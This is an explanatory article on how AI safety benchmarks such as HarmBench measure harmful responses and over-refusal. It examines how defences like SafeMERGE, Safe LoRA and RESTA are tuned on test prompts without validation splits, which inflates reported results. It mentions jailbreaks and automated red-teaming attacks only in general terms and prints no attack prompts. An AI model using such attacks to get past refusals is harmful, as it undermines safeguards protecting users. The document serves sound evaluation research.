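# Tuning safety defences on the test set: benchmarks without validation splits and inflated results

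## Safety benchmarks, defences and the three uses of data

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts that request something harmful, with a procedure for deciding whether a model's responses are harmful. Researchers run a model on every prompt, label the responses and report the share that are harmful. They use that number to compare both models and defences. A defence is any change to a model or its surroundings that aims to reduce harmful responses, such as a filter, extra training or an edit of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). Most defences have settings that someone must pick by hand. If a designer tries several values on the benchmark and keeps the one with the best score, the published score reflects both the defence's effect and the search for the best setting.

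### What a safety benchmark contains

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour for *HarmBench*, 400 in text alone and 110 that include an image. They started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and covered cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment and copyright violations, among other topics. Most of the earlier evaluations that they surveyed had fewer than 100 distinct behaviours.

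The headline number is the harmful-response rate:

harmful-response rate = responses judged harmful ÷ prompts in the benchmark

If a model gives harmful responses to 30 of 200 prompts, its harmful response rate is 15%, and lower is better. Some benchmarks modify the requests with attacks, or jailbreaks, which are rewordings and tricks designed to get past a model's refusals. Researchers then call this rate the attack success rate. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of reasoning models in several languages, defines it as the proportion of queries for which the response fulfils the malicious intent.

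Researchers usually automate the labelling of responses as harmful or harmless, because they have hundreds of prompts and many models to compare. The model or rule that assigns the labels is called the judge. The crudest judges search for stock phrases. One judge in *SoK* (2025), a comparison of prompt attacks and defences, marks a response as harmless if it contains any term from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and even "is not". Such a rule detects only the format of a refusal, so it can miss harmful content when a response apologises and then complies. For this reason many researchers use a second language model as the judge. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge to count a response as an answer, not a refusal, if it opens with a disclaimer and then delivers the harmful material.

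The choice of judge can change the result considerably, and so can seemingly minor settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that with a phrase-matching judge, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates can change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and considered comparisons across earlier papers effectively meaningless because those papers had not standardised it.

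Even with a good judge, the rate is a narrow measurement. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They also object to calling this proportion a probability of unsafe behaviour. It is an observed frequency that describes a model's resistance to the prompts tested.

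A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmful-response rate of 0%, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for this, consists of harmless prompts that can set off an unnecessary refusal. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program might do so. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* marks a refusal as correct on the harmful prompts and as an error on XSTest. Many papers also test ordinary ability, because a defence can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. For example, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports attack success, over-refusal on XSTest and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

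Researchers should distinguish refusal from harmlessness, because a response can be both a refusal and unsafe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the model Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think explicitly refused 86.2% of the time on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but only 75.0% of its responses counted as safe. At least 11% of its responses were therefore both refusals and unsafe. The paper also describes high refusal rates on this benchmark as a possible sign of over-refusal. That inference is weak, because models should refuse harmful requests and only harmless prompts can reveal over-refusal.

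### Defences and their settings

Mazeika and colleagues divide defences into those that add something around an unchanged model, such as an input or output filter, and those that change the model itself, for instance by further training. A hypothetical filter can illustrate what a defence's settings do.

The filter reads each incoming prompt and gives it a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the prompt looks more harmful. It blocks every prompt whose score reaches a threshold, and the user receives a refusal. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model behind the filter answers whatever gets through, and that the judge labels every answer to a harmful prompt harmful. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts the filter might perform like this:

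| Threshold | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmful-response rate | Harmless prompts blocked | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 20% | 8 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 10% | 24 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 192 | 4% | 70 | 35% |

A lower threshold blocks more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, so no value is best on both counts. A designer who cares only about the harmful-response rate would choose 0.3 and turn away a third of legitimate users. A more sensible rule might be to choose the threshold with the lowest harmful-response rate among those with at most 5% over-refusal. Under that rule, the designer would choose 0.7 from the four thresholds in the table.

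The threshold is a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer chooses and the method does not learn in training. The filter's scoring was learned from labelled examples by a training procedure that adjusted a large number of internal weights. Real defences often have several hyperparameters. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence with a threshold that determines which layers of a model to blend with layers from a safer one, and a weight that sets the proportions of the blend. A configuration is one complete choice of values for all of a defence's hyperparameters. The number of configurations grows quickly, since three hyperparameters with four candidate values each already make 64.

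### Training, validation and test data

Choosing among these configurations requires evidence. *Methodology*, a set of lecture slides (Sheldon, 2014), separates two questions with an example in which the US Postal Service uses a program to tell handwritten 4s from 9s and pays a dollar for every mistake. Choosing the program setting that will make the fewest mistakes is model selection, and forecasting how much money to set aside for next year's mistakes is model assessment.

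Each job needs its own examples. The training set is used to fit the weights, so for the filter it is the labelled prompts from which the filter learns to score. The validation set is used to compare configurations, so the designer would run all the candidate thresholds on it and pick one. The test set is then used to estimate how well the chosen configuration will do on unseen prompts. Sheldon reproduces a page from the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, who recommend randomly dividing the data into these three parts when data are plentiful. They describe half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing as typical, but give no general rule. They recommend keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

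The reason for keeping the test set in a vault is statistical. At one fixed threshold, the filter has some true harmful-response rate, say 20%, over the whole population of harmful prompts that the benchmark represents. A random sample of 200 prompts will rarely give exactly 20%. The typical error is a little under 3 percentage points in either direction. Over many such samples the errors average out to zero, which makes the measured rate an unbiased estimate of the true one.

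That cancellation fails when the designer uses the sample to choose which threshold to report. Suppose the designer tries one more threshold, 0.65, whose true over-refusal rate is 6%, above the 5% limit. On 200 harmless prompts it would block 12 on average, but in about a third of such samples it would block 10 or fewer and pass. If it happens to block 9, the designer adopts it and reports 4.5% over-refusal, together with the lower harmful-response rate that a stricter threshold brings. If it had blocked more than 10, the designer would have rejected it and reported a different threshold, so the unlucky scores that would offset the lucky ones are never published.

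In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain that a score on held-out data is a valid estimate of true accuracy because the predictor does not depend on those data. They name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent way in which researchers break this independence. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech define a test set that influences such choices as a validation set, and state that its estimate of accuracy is too optimistic.

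An unbiased estimate also requires test examples that resemble future cases. Lecturers usually assume that all the examples are a random sample from one population. Safety researchers mostly write or collect their prompts by hand, so it is unclear which population a given benchmark represents. Even when the test set is kept out of training and tuning, the score only measures performance on the kinds of requests that the benchmark's makers thought to include.

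### Test-tuning and validation-tuning

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) call the two ways of choosing a configuration validation-tuning and test-tuning. In validation-tuning, the researcher chooses the candidate with the best validation score and reports its score on the test set. In test-tuning, the researcher scores every candidate on the test set and reports the best score. If both procedures start from the same candidates, the test-tuned score is always at least as good, because it is the best test score any candidate achieves. The two scores are equal when both procedures choose the same configuration or configurations with the same test score.

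The procedure a researcher followed depends on whether they also used the examples behind the reported score to choose the configuration, not on the names of the data files. Sheldon warns that people use "validation" and "test" inconsistently. Fregonara and colleagues point to well-known image-recognition projects whose code labels a validation split as the test set, and which report their results on it.

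Test-tuning is a much weaker intervention than training on the test prompts. If a designer added the benchmark's 200 harmful prompts to the filter's training data, training could adjust every weight to fit those exact prompts. The filter could then block all 200 without getting any better at recognising new harmful requests. A designer who tunes a single threshold can only raise or lower it for every prompt at once, so it cannot store a separate answer for each prompt.

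Fregonara and colleagues ran both procedures on ordinary classification tasks and measured accuracy. On MNIST-1D, a small synthetic benchmark derived from images of digits, their best network averaged 64.6% with validation-tuning and 65.6% with test-tuning. When they trained directly on the test data, every network reached 100%. On three language tasks, training on the test data gave between 98.9% and 100%. These near-perfect scores have almost nothing to do with ability, whereas the test-tuned 65.6% is still roughly right.

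In theory, a hyperparameter is an adjustable number, no different in kind from a weight, so the boundary between tuning and training is not sharp. Tuning on the test set usually has only a mild effect, as Fregonara and colleagues note, because a hyperparameter acts on the whole model and researchers try only a handful of configurations. A defence with a separate blending weight for every layer, tuned by an automatic search over thousands of combinations, would lose much of that protection.

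Contamination is a separate problem. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and Yu and colleagues warn that this text may include supposedly held-out test examples from published benchmarks. This can happen without any decision by the designer of a defence, who may not know about it and often cannot check. A validation split stops the designer from choosing a threshold on the test prompts, but it does nothing about contamination if both halves of the benchmark have been online for years. Freshly written prompts avoid contamination, but a designer can still tune a defence on them.

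Suppose a paper reports a fall in the harmful-response rate from 20% to 12%, but the researchers chose the defence's settings using the same prompts that produced the 12%. The model had not seen those prompts in training, and the defence may well work. But on new prompts it may give a rate of 14% or exceed the over-refusal limit it appeared to meet, and a rival defence that scored 13% may be just as good. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman caution that a score obtained by repeated selection on the test set can understate the true error "sometimes substantially". Fregonara and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the inflation is often small and barely changes rankings, but they measured the accuracy of image and text classifiers, not the harmful-response rate of defences.

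## Why many safety benchmarks come without a validation split

The easiest way to keep tuning separate from testing is for a benchmark's makers to specify which prompts are for each. Few early safety benchmarks came with such a split. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations of automated red teaming, the use of software to find prompts that draw harmful responses from a model. Only one, the red-teaming track of a 2023 competition called TDC, had an official set of held-out requests. Mazeika had worked on that one too.

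### Which sets have an official split

The table lists the other evaluations in that survey, with HarmBench in the last row. It also gives the year of the paper in which each evaluation appeared.

| Evaluation set | Year | Harmful requests | Judge | Official split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text, data leaks, contact details and bias | 2022 | One broad behaviour and three other tasks | Trained classifier and fixed rules | No |
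| AdvBench | 2023 | The full set | Phrase matching; a GPT model in a later paper | No |
| Subset of AdvBench | 2023 | 50 | GPT-4 | No |
| Broad categories of harm | 2023 | 43 | GPT-4 | No |
| Unnamed set | 2023 | 40 | Human readers | No |
| GPTFuzzer's set | 2023 | 100 | Trained classifier | No |
| Unnamed set | 2023 | 390 | ChatGLM, a language model | No |
| Unnamed set | 2024 | 42 | GPT-4 | No |
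| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | Trained classifier; text matching for copyright | 100 validation, 410 test |

Every benchmark in the rows above HarmBench comes from research on attacks. The researchers needed only one list of harmful requests to show how often an attack succeeds.

Datasets for building content filters are divided differently. Aegis 2.0, listed by the AI security company Mindgard, contains 33,416 labelled exchanges between people and language models, split into 30,007 for training, 1,445 for validation and 1,964 for testing. The test set alone is almost four times the size of HarmBench. Filters need training data, so the makers of such a dataset have to think from the start about how to divide it.

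The largest survey of the field does not report how many benchmarks have a validation split. Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks on nine features, including the type of risk, the form of the metric, the treatment of severity and the number of conversational turns, but none of the nine concerns validation splits. The survey's other percentages cannot be used to estimate the share of benchmarks that have one.

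The reviewers found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data, so a designer can tune a defence by rerunning exactly the same prompts after every change of setting. Tuning is harder on a benchmark that searches for new attack prompts. JADE, which looks for new attack patterns within known kinds of failure, is one of the few the reviewers did not code as fixed. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that their makers had defined in advance, and that 68% rely on a single question and answer.

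Almost all of the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty in their scores, usually in a disclaimer about disagreement between judges, unstable model behaviour or the limits of a sample. Most of the effort to reduce this uncertainty goes into making the judges or human labellers more reliable, which does not correct for a setting chosen on the test prompts.

Yu and colleagues also wrote a 37-item checklist for people who design safety benchmarks. Its items include checking for contamination, recording random seeds and fixing the version of the judge, but none covers separate validation prompts, so a benchmark could satisfy all 37 and still give people who design defences only test prompts. When Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, they found 7 items fully addressed, 15 partly and 15 not at all. They regard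 the counts from their wider review as indicative trends, since they coded the benchmarks by hand and stopped when further batches showed no new patterns.

### HarmBench's validation and test behaviours

HarmBench has a validation split, and Mazeika and colleagues also forbid developers of attacks and defences to tune on the 410 test behaviours or on any behaviour with the same meaning. If the rule covered only the test behaviours themselves, a developer could easily paraphrase them and tune on the paraphrases, which would defeat the purpose of the rule without breaking it.

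They drew the validation part by stratified sampling, which means sampling separately within each combination of topic and type of request, and then adjusted the numbers by hand. The paper gives the validation counts and the totals, and subtraction gives the test counts:

| Type of behaviour | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: a request that stands alone | 40 | 160 | 200 |
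| Contextual: a request about an accompanying text | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Copyright: a request for protected text | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Multimodal: a request about an image | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| All | 100 | 410 | 510 |

The validation split therefore has a similar mix of types to the test split. The mix of topics matches slightly less closely, because the topic categories were revised after the split was made.

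The main reason given for a validation split is that an automated attack should work on a new harmful request without anyone adjusting it. If researchers tune its settings by hand for each request, the attack is no longer automatic. They can tell the difference only by testing on requests they did not use in development, and the same applies to defences.

A validation split also helps people tune attacks and defences. Mazeika and colleagues wanted people to develop the two against each other on HarmBench, and expected this to put heavy optimisation pressure on its metric. Their paper presents R2D2, a defence that trains a model on a pool of attack prompts while an automated attack keeps updating them. Its settings include a pool of 180 prompts, 500 training steps and a reset of 20% of the pool every 50 steps. Researchers can look for better settings by comparing candidates on the 100 validation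 behaviours and keeping the other 410 for testing.

HarmBench applies the same separation to its judges. The official test judge is a version of the language model Llama 2 trained to label responses. The validation judge, for use during development, is built from a different model, Mistral 7B, with half of the training examples. Some earlier attacks had used the same judge to steer their search and to score the result, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that this can produce a method fitted to the judge. A defence can also be fitted to its judge. If the judge tends to miss harmful content in a certain format, a threshold that happens to let through responses in that format will look better than it is.

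How well the second judge protects against this is open to question. On about 600 responses labelled by people, the test judge made 41 errors and the validation judge 51, and 26 of the errors were common to both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the judges are distinct enough. But two judges whose errors were unrelated would share only three or four by chance. Here, more than 60% of the test judge's errors were also errors of the validation judge. Some overlap is natural, since certain responses are hard for any judge to label. Even so, a configuration that benefits from the validation judge's mistakes will often benefit from the test judge's mistakes as well. (The paper also gives the validation judge's agreement with people as 88.6%, which does not fit 51 errors in 600; that would be 91.5%.)

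The test judge's reported accuracy partly reflects tuning on the test labels. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted their instructions to GPT-4 until its labels agreed well with the human ones. They then trained the Llama 2 judge to imitate GPT-4 over 15 rounds, and reported 93.2% agreement with the same human labels they had used to adjust the instructions. The judge also averaged 95.7% on three sets of awkward responses, such as refusals that turn into compliance. This is some evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of the labelled set, but it does not replace a test on a fresh sample of ordinary responses with human labels.

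### Whether later work keeps the two parts apart

Some later users of HarmBench have not kept its validation and test behaviours separate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran seven attacks on all 510 behaviours. The safety leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models, has probably also pooled the two sets for text behaviours. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *helm harmbench*, the leaderboard has results for 81 models on 400 items, and HarmBench has exactly 400 text behaviours, including 80 for validation.

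Pooling does no harm when the aim is to compare finished models that nobody tuned on these prompts. It becomes a problem once somebody enters a defence whose settings came from the validation part, as HarmBench's rule permits. Suppose that the defence has a true harmful-response rate of 10%, and that its chosen configuration scored a lucky 6% on the 80 validation prompts. If it scores exactly 10% on the 320 test prompts, the pooled result is:

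(0.06 × 80 + 0.10 × 320) ÷ 400 = 9.2%

Although the designer followed the rule, the leaderboard rate is 0.8 percentage points too low. The error is small because four fifths of the prompts are clean, but readers cannot correct for it without separate results for the two parts.

Published comparisons also mix different selections from the benchmark. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has one entry for 159 standard test behaviours and another for 200 standard behaviours. The first is almost certainly the official test part, although the paper's counts imply 160. The second covers the test and validation parts together. Some researchers therefore seem to keep the validation part separate, and their scores do not belong in the same ranking as scores on all 200.

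The download counts for the two judges add only weak evidence of widespread test-tuning. A listing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, showed about 13,500 downloads for the text version of the test judge and 1,050 for the validation judge. A large gap is expected anyway, because everyone who reports a HarmBench score needs the test judge, including people who tune nothing. Researchers can also follow the rule with their own validation judge. Neither the counts nor the website entries show how many defence papers chose their settings on the test behaviours.

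### Reasons for leaving a set undivided

Mazeika and colleagues explain at length why they divided HarmBench into validation and test sets. Written explanations for not splitting a benchmark are harder to find, and most of the likely reasons are inferred from how researchers make and use benchmarks.

Many safety benchmarks probably lack a validation split because their makers meant to test finished models. Yu and colleagues describe the usual practice in machine learning, in which researchers hold out a test set from a larger dataset. Many safety benchmarks had no larger dataset to draw from, because someone wrote their harmful requests specifically as a test. Measuring how often an existing model complies with those requests involves no settings to choose, so it doesn't require a validation split. One becomes necessary when other people later use the same requests to develop defences. HarmBench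 fits this explanation well, since its makers planned for defence development from the beginning and supplied a split.

Benchmark size is another likely reason. Every prompt moved to a validation split shrinks the test split and makes the reported score less precise. The next table shows the size of this effect. The middle column gives the typical random error of a measured rate when the true harmful-response rate is 20%. The last column is for a defence that gave no harmful responses in the test, and gives the highest true rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing that result.

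| Prompts scored | Typical error at a true rate of 20% | True rate still compatible with zero harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 points | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 1.5% |
| 410 | 2.0 points | 0.7% |
| 510 | 1.8 points | 0.6% |

Splitting the 50-request subset of AdvBench evenly would raise the typical error from 5.7 to 8.0 points. A defence with a perfect score on the remaining 25 prompts could still have a true failure rate above 11%. The 25 validation prompts would be just as noisy, so they would do little to help a designer choose between two similar thresholds. With so few prompts, keeping the set whole is reasonable for anyone who only wants to test models.

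The argument that splitting a benchmark makes its results less precise is much weaker for larger sets. HarmBench set aside a fifth of its behaviours for validation, and its typical error rose by only about 0.2 points. The extra precision of an undivided set is also of limited value to a designer who has tuned on it. The loss of precision is greater for anyone who needs results by type of request, since the validation part contains only 20 copyright behaviours and the typical error on those is 9 points at a true rate of 20%.

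Writing more prompts would help, but good ones take work. HarmBench wrote its behaviours by hand, then went through them repeatedly to remove or change requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as a biology student asking how to insert DNA into a virus. It also aimed for a good share of requests that a search engine could not satisfy. When one author tried Google on 20 requests from each of three sets, the searches succeeded for 50% of those from AdvBench, 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct and none of HarmBench's contextual behaviours. Getting that result required supplying a specific document or other background text with each contextual request.

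This obstacle is shrinking because language models can now draft the prompts. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model wrote most of the prompts in AIR 2024, and people then reviewed them. Review still takes time, and a model's drafts may be too similar to count as separate tests. But a benchmark's makers could produce a hundred extra validation prompts this way with far less work than writing them by hand.

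Caution about publishing harmful material might also keep sets small by discouraging teams from writing and releasing more prompts. The HarmBench team checked its requests and background texts for details that could help a wrongdoer, and trimmed what it found. For the copyright behaviours it released only cryptographic hashes, which let a program recognise the protected text but do not let anyone reconstruct it. Such caution does not explain why a team would leave its existing prompts undivided, since marking some of them as validation prompts, as HarmBench did with 100 of its 510, releases no new harmful text.

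The best-documented reason is comparability, although it explains why researchers reuse whole benchmarks more than why the benchmarks were published without a split. Yu and colleagues describe traditional benchmarks as fixed test sets that researchers reuse so that their results can be compared. Djuhera and colleagues followed earlier papers in testing SafeMERGE on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests, and say that using the same models and datasets as earlier studies allows fair comparisons. Once the first few papers report scores on all of a benchmark's prompts, researchers who set half of them aside can no longer compare their scores directly with the published ones.

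That is a real drawback if a paper copies its rivals' scores from earlier publications, but a much smaller one if the researchers run the rival defences themselves. Djuhera and colleagues report results for four other defences on the same fine-tuned models as their own, so the comparison would have been just as fair on any part of DirectHarm, provided that every method was tested on the same prompts. Copied scores are also less comparable than they look, because papers differ in the judges and response lengths they use. Researchers could still allow comparison with published scores by reporting the full-set score beside their main result on the held-out part, with a note that the full set includes prompts used for tuning. Those who use the whole set for their headline score still need other prompts for choosing thresholds and weights.

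## How benchmark prompts end up setting a defence's hyperparameters

When a benchmark has no validation split, the easy way to tune a defence is to run candidate settings on the test prompts and keep what works. SafeMERGE is a well-documented case, because Djuhera and colleagues published the comparisons behind most of their settings. In an appendix to the 2026 version of their paper, they also discuss tuning on test prompts and try to check whether it distorted their results.

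### How SafeMERGE works

SafeMERGE repairs a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task such as school mathematics. A fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small separate update for selected layers. SafeMERGE then edits these updates in four steps:

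1. Train a safe model. Starting again from the original chat model, the designer fine-tunes it on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Each layer now has a task update, ΔW_f, and a safe update, ΔW_s.
2. Find a safety direction for each layer. The designer subtracts the weights of the base model, which has had no training in chatting or refusing, from the weights of the chat model: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
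3. Compare the task update with that direction. The method projects ΔW_f onto the safety direction and calculates the cosine similarity ρ between the update and its projection. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.
4. Merge the layers that have drifted. If ρ is below a threshold τ, the new update is αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s. Otherwise the layer keeps its task update.

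Suppose α is 0.8 and one weight in a drifting layer changed by +0.010 in the task update and by −0.005 in the safe update. After merging, its change is 0.8 × 0.010 − 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.007. Raising τ merges more layers, and lowering α gives the safe model a larger share of each merged layer.

Calculating ρ requires no prompts, harmful or harmless, but a designer must still choose the similarity threshold and how much of the safe update to mix in. To set these, Djuhera and colleagues measured harmfulness and task accuracy at different settings.

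SafeMERGE's result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is typical of those claimed for the method. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 73.8% to 78.2%, but also raised its harmful-response rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE cut that rate to 8.8% and kept accuracy at 78.5%. On HEx-PHI, the other set of harmful requests, it cut the rate from 14.7% to 6.3%.

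DirectHarm has 400 prompts, so a fall from 28.3% to 8.8% means about 78 fewer harmful responses. A lucky choice among similar thresholds could not produce an effect that large. The comparison with other defences is less secure, because the best rival on DirectHarm, RESTA, scored 11.9%, a gap of 3.1 points or about a dozen responses.

### The choices behind the 8.8%

At least five choices in SafeMERGE have published harmfulness scores behind them, all from the benchmarks that supply the headline results.

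| Choice | Candidates | Benchmark used in the comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | Training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 examples | DirectHarm and HEx-PHI | The safest of the four |
| Measure of drift | Cosine similarity or Euclidean distance | DirectHarm | Cosine similarity |
| Threshold τ | A range of values up to 1 | DirectHarm | 0.7 for Llama-2, 0.75 for Llama-3.1, 0.65 for Qwen-2 |
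| Weight α | Several mixtures, including some whose shares do not add up to 1 | DirectHarm | Best between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Merging rule | Linear, DARE-linear or TIES | DirectHarm and HEx-PHI | Linear |

Some of these decisions were so clear that any reasonable set of validation prompts would have led to the same choice. For example, with Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity, the Llama-3.1 model's accuracy dropped to 42.1% and its DirectHarm rate was 17.4%.

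The choice of safe model was much closer. For Llama-3.1, the four candidates scored 8.9%, 7.1%, 6.3% and 6.4% on DirectHarm as the number of training examples grew. The last two differ by less than one response in 400. For Qwen-2, the model trained on 500 examples did better on DirectHarm (6.8% against 7.5%), but the one trained on 1,000 did better on HEx-PHI (3.0% against 3.3%). Djuhera and colleagues sampled the responses at random, at a temperature of 1, so rerunning the same models could reverse rankings this close. Any luck in the choice should have little effect on the final score, however, because the safe model supplies only 20% or 30% of each merged layer at the weights they used in their threshold plots.

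Djuhera and colleagues tuned τ separately for each model, but they used the linear merging rule, the weighted average in step 4, for all of them. The alternatives were DARE, which first drops a random part of each update and scales up the rest, and TIES, which is meant to resolve conflicts between the updates. On Llama-2 fine-tuned on GSM8K, TIES gave a DirectHarm rate of 5.8%, against 7.5% for the linear rule, and lowered accuracy by only half a point. A designer who picked the rule with the lowest score for each model would have reported 5.8%. Djuhera and colleagues kept the linear rule because TIES did badly nearly everywhere else.

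The published plots for τ and α use DirectHarm, so the search for these settings probably affected the HEx-PHI scores less. Across the eight combinations of model and task in the main results, SafeMERGE beats the best rival by an average of 2.0 points on DirectHarm but only 0.4 points on HEx-PHI. Tuning on the test set would produce this difference, but so could the generally lower harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, which leave less room for a large lead. The rivals' settings also came from the same benchmarks.

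Checking the results with a different judge does not rule out overfitting to the benchmark prompts either. Djuhera and colleagues relabelled the responses with ShieldGemma, and SafeMERGE's DirectHarm rate on the Llama-3.1 model was 8.3%, against 11.6% for RESTA. This makes it less likely that SafeMERGE does well only because the main judge, Llama Guard, misses some of its harmful responses. But both judges labelled responses to the same prompts, so a configuration that happens to work well on those prompts would score well with both.

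### How the rival defences got their settings

Djuhera and colleagues point out that DirectHarm and HEx-PHI have no validation split, and call tuning on the test set "standard practice". They say all relevant earlier work tuned this way, including the work on the four defences in their comparison. The original papers on two of these defences, SafeLoRA and RESTA, only partly support this claim.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the layer comparison that SafeMERGE uses. Safe LoRA needs no safe model because it replaces each drifting update with that update's projection onto the safety direction. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues set τ to 0.35, which selected 7 layers, about 11% of the total.

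They also plotted harmfulness against summary quality at different thresholds, and described the point at about 11% of layers as well balanced. The harmfulness scores come from the same benchmark they report results on, which covers 11 categories of harm. They set aside 200 examples from the Alpaca dataset for validation, but those are ordinary instructions, and they mention no separate harmful prompts for choosing the threshold. This suggests that they chose it by looking at the trade-off on their test prompts.

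That reading is not certain. Their plot of similarity scores shows only a few layers with notably low values, so a designer could have chosen the threshold from the plot without seeing any harmfulness score. For models fine-tuned purely on harmful examples, they projected every layer and justified this by the distance between the original and projected weights, an argument that also requires no prompts.

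Their other layer counts are harder to explain without tuning on the test set. They projected about 35% of the layers for Llama-3 and present this as the amount needed for a good trade-off between utility and safety, which can't be known without measuring both. They also projected 18 layers of Llama-2 when the proportion of harmful training examples rose to 30%, and 34 layers when it rose to 50%.

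Hsu and colleagues compared even the exact and simplified versions of the projection formula on harmfulness. After training on harmful examples, the simplified version scored 1.055 and the exact one 1.18, on a scale from 1 to 5 where lower is safer. There was also a good independent reason to prefer the simplified version, which took 0.0086 seconds to calculate instead of 2.17. SafeMERGE uses the simplified version too, so its formula had already been tested on harmful prompts.

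RESTA shows less evidence of tuning on the test set. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) train a copy of the chat model to answer harmful questions and subtract its weights from the original's. They call the difference a safety vector and add a fraction γ of it to the fine-tuned model. One variant also discards a random share p of the weight changes from fine-tuning before adding the vector.

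The researchers used γ = 0.5 and p = 0.3 for all their models and said these values work stably across tasks. For one model, they plotted the effect of other values of γ on CatQA, their own benchmark of 550 harmful questions. Task performance stayed close to its original level up to γ = 1, while safety kept improving. If they had wanted the best score, they would have chosen a value near 1. They list the lack of an extensive test of γ and p as a limitation, which they attribute to their budget.

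RESTA's use of CatQA is closer to training on test prompts than to choosing a hyperparameter on them. To build the harmful copy, Bhardwaj and colleagues took 100 CatQA questions that a fine-tuned model had answered harmfully and trained on harmful answers to them. The safety vector therefore pushes a model away from answering those questions. The 100 questions were probably still in the scored set, because some of the published CatQA rates, such as 1.27% and 1.82%, match 7 and 10 responses out of CatQA's 550 questions.

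Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, so they tested RESTA on three other sets of harmful questions. In models fine-tuned with LoRA, the basic version of RESTA cut the average harmful-response rate by 61% on CatQA and by 65% to 69% on the other sets. The smaller reduction on CatQA is reassuring, because if the 100 questions had given RESTA a large unfair advantage, the reduction should have been larger there than on the other sets.

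The claim about standard practice better matches how Djuhera and colleagues ran the rival defences in their own experiments. They tried SafeLoRA thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. For SafeInstruct, which mixes safe answers to harmful questions into the fine-tuning data, they tried four amounts of these safe examples and kept the safest model. For RESTA, they compared two sources of harmful data, two merging rules and a range of weights, measuring harmfulness on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI. This is fairer than tuning SafeMERGE carefully and leaving its rivals at their defaults.

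The search for RESTA's weight may still have stopped too early. The best weight found was 0.5, the largest tried, and the plot by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggests that a larger weight could make a model safer, so RESTA may be able to get below 11.9% on DirectHarm. But its accuracy on GSM8K had already fallen to 74.2%, and a larger weight might have lowered it too much to justify the gain in safety.

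### The 20/80 check

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the search with a split to check whether tuning on the test set had misled them. For the Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on GSM8K, they tuned the hyperparameters on 20% of the data and evaluated the result on the other 80%. The best threshold was about 0.7. They describe the scores on the 80% as statistically consistent with their main results and conclude that searching the full set does not lead to overfitting.

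The check is a good idea, but it cannot support such a broad conclusion. It covers only one of the eight combinations of model and task. τ is the only hyperparameter it gives a value for, and nothing indicates that the safe model or the merging rule was chosen afresh. If those choices came from the earlier search, the held-out prompts had already influenced them. The paper also reports no scores for the held-out part, so readers cannot verify the consistency.

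Djuhera and colleagues describe τ = 0.7 as identical to the default from their full search, but their main text gives 0.75 as the best threshold for Llama-3.1. The difference may be harmless, since moving τ from 0.70 to 0.75 has an effect only if some layer's similarity lies between those values. Readers can't tell whether it mattered without the held-out scores.

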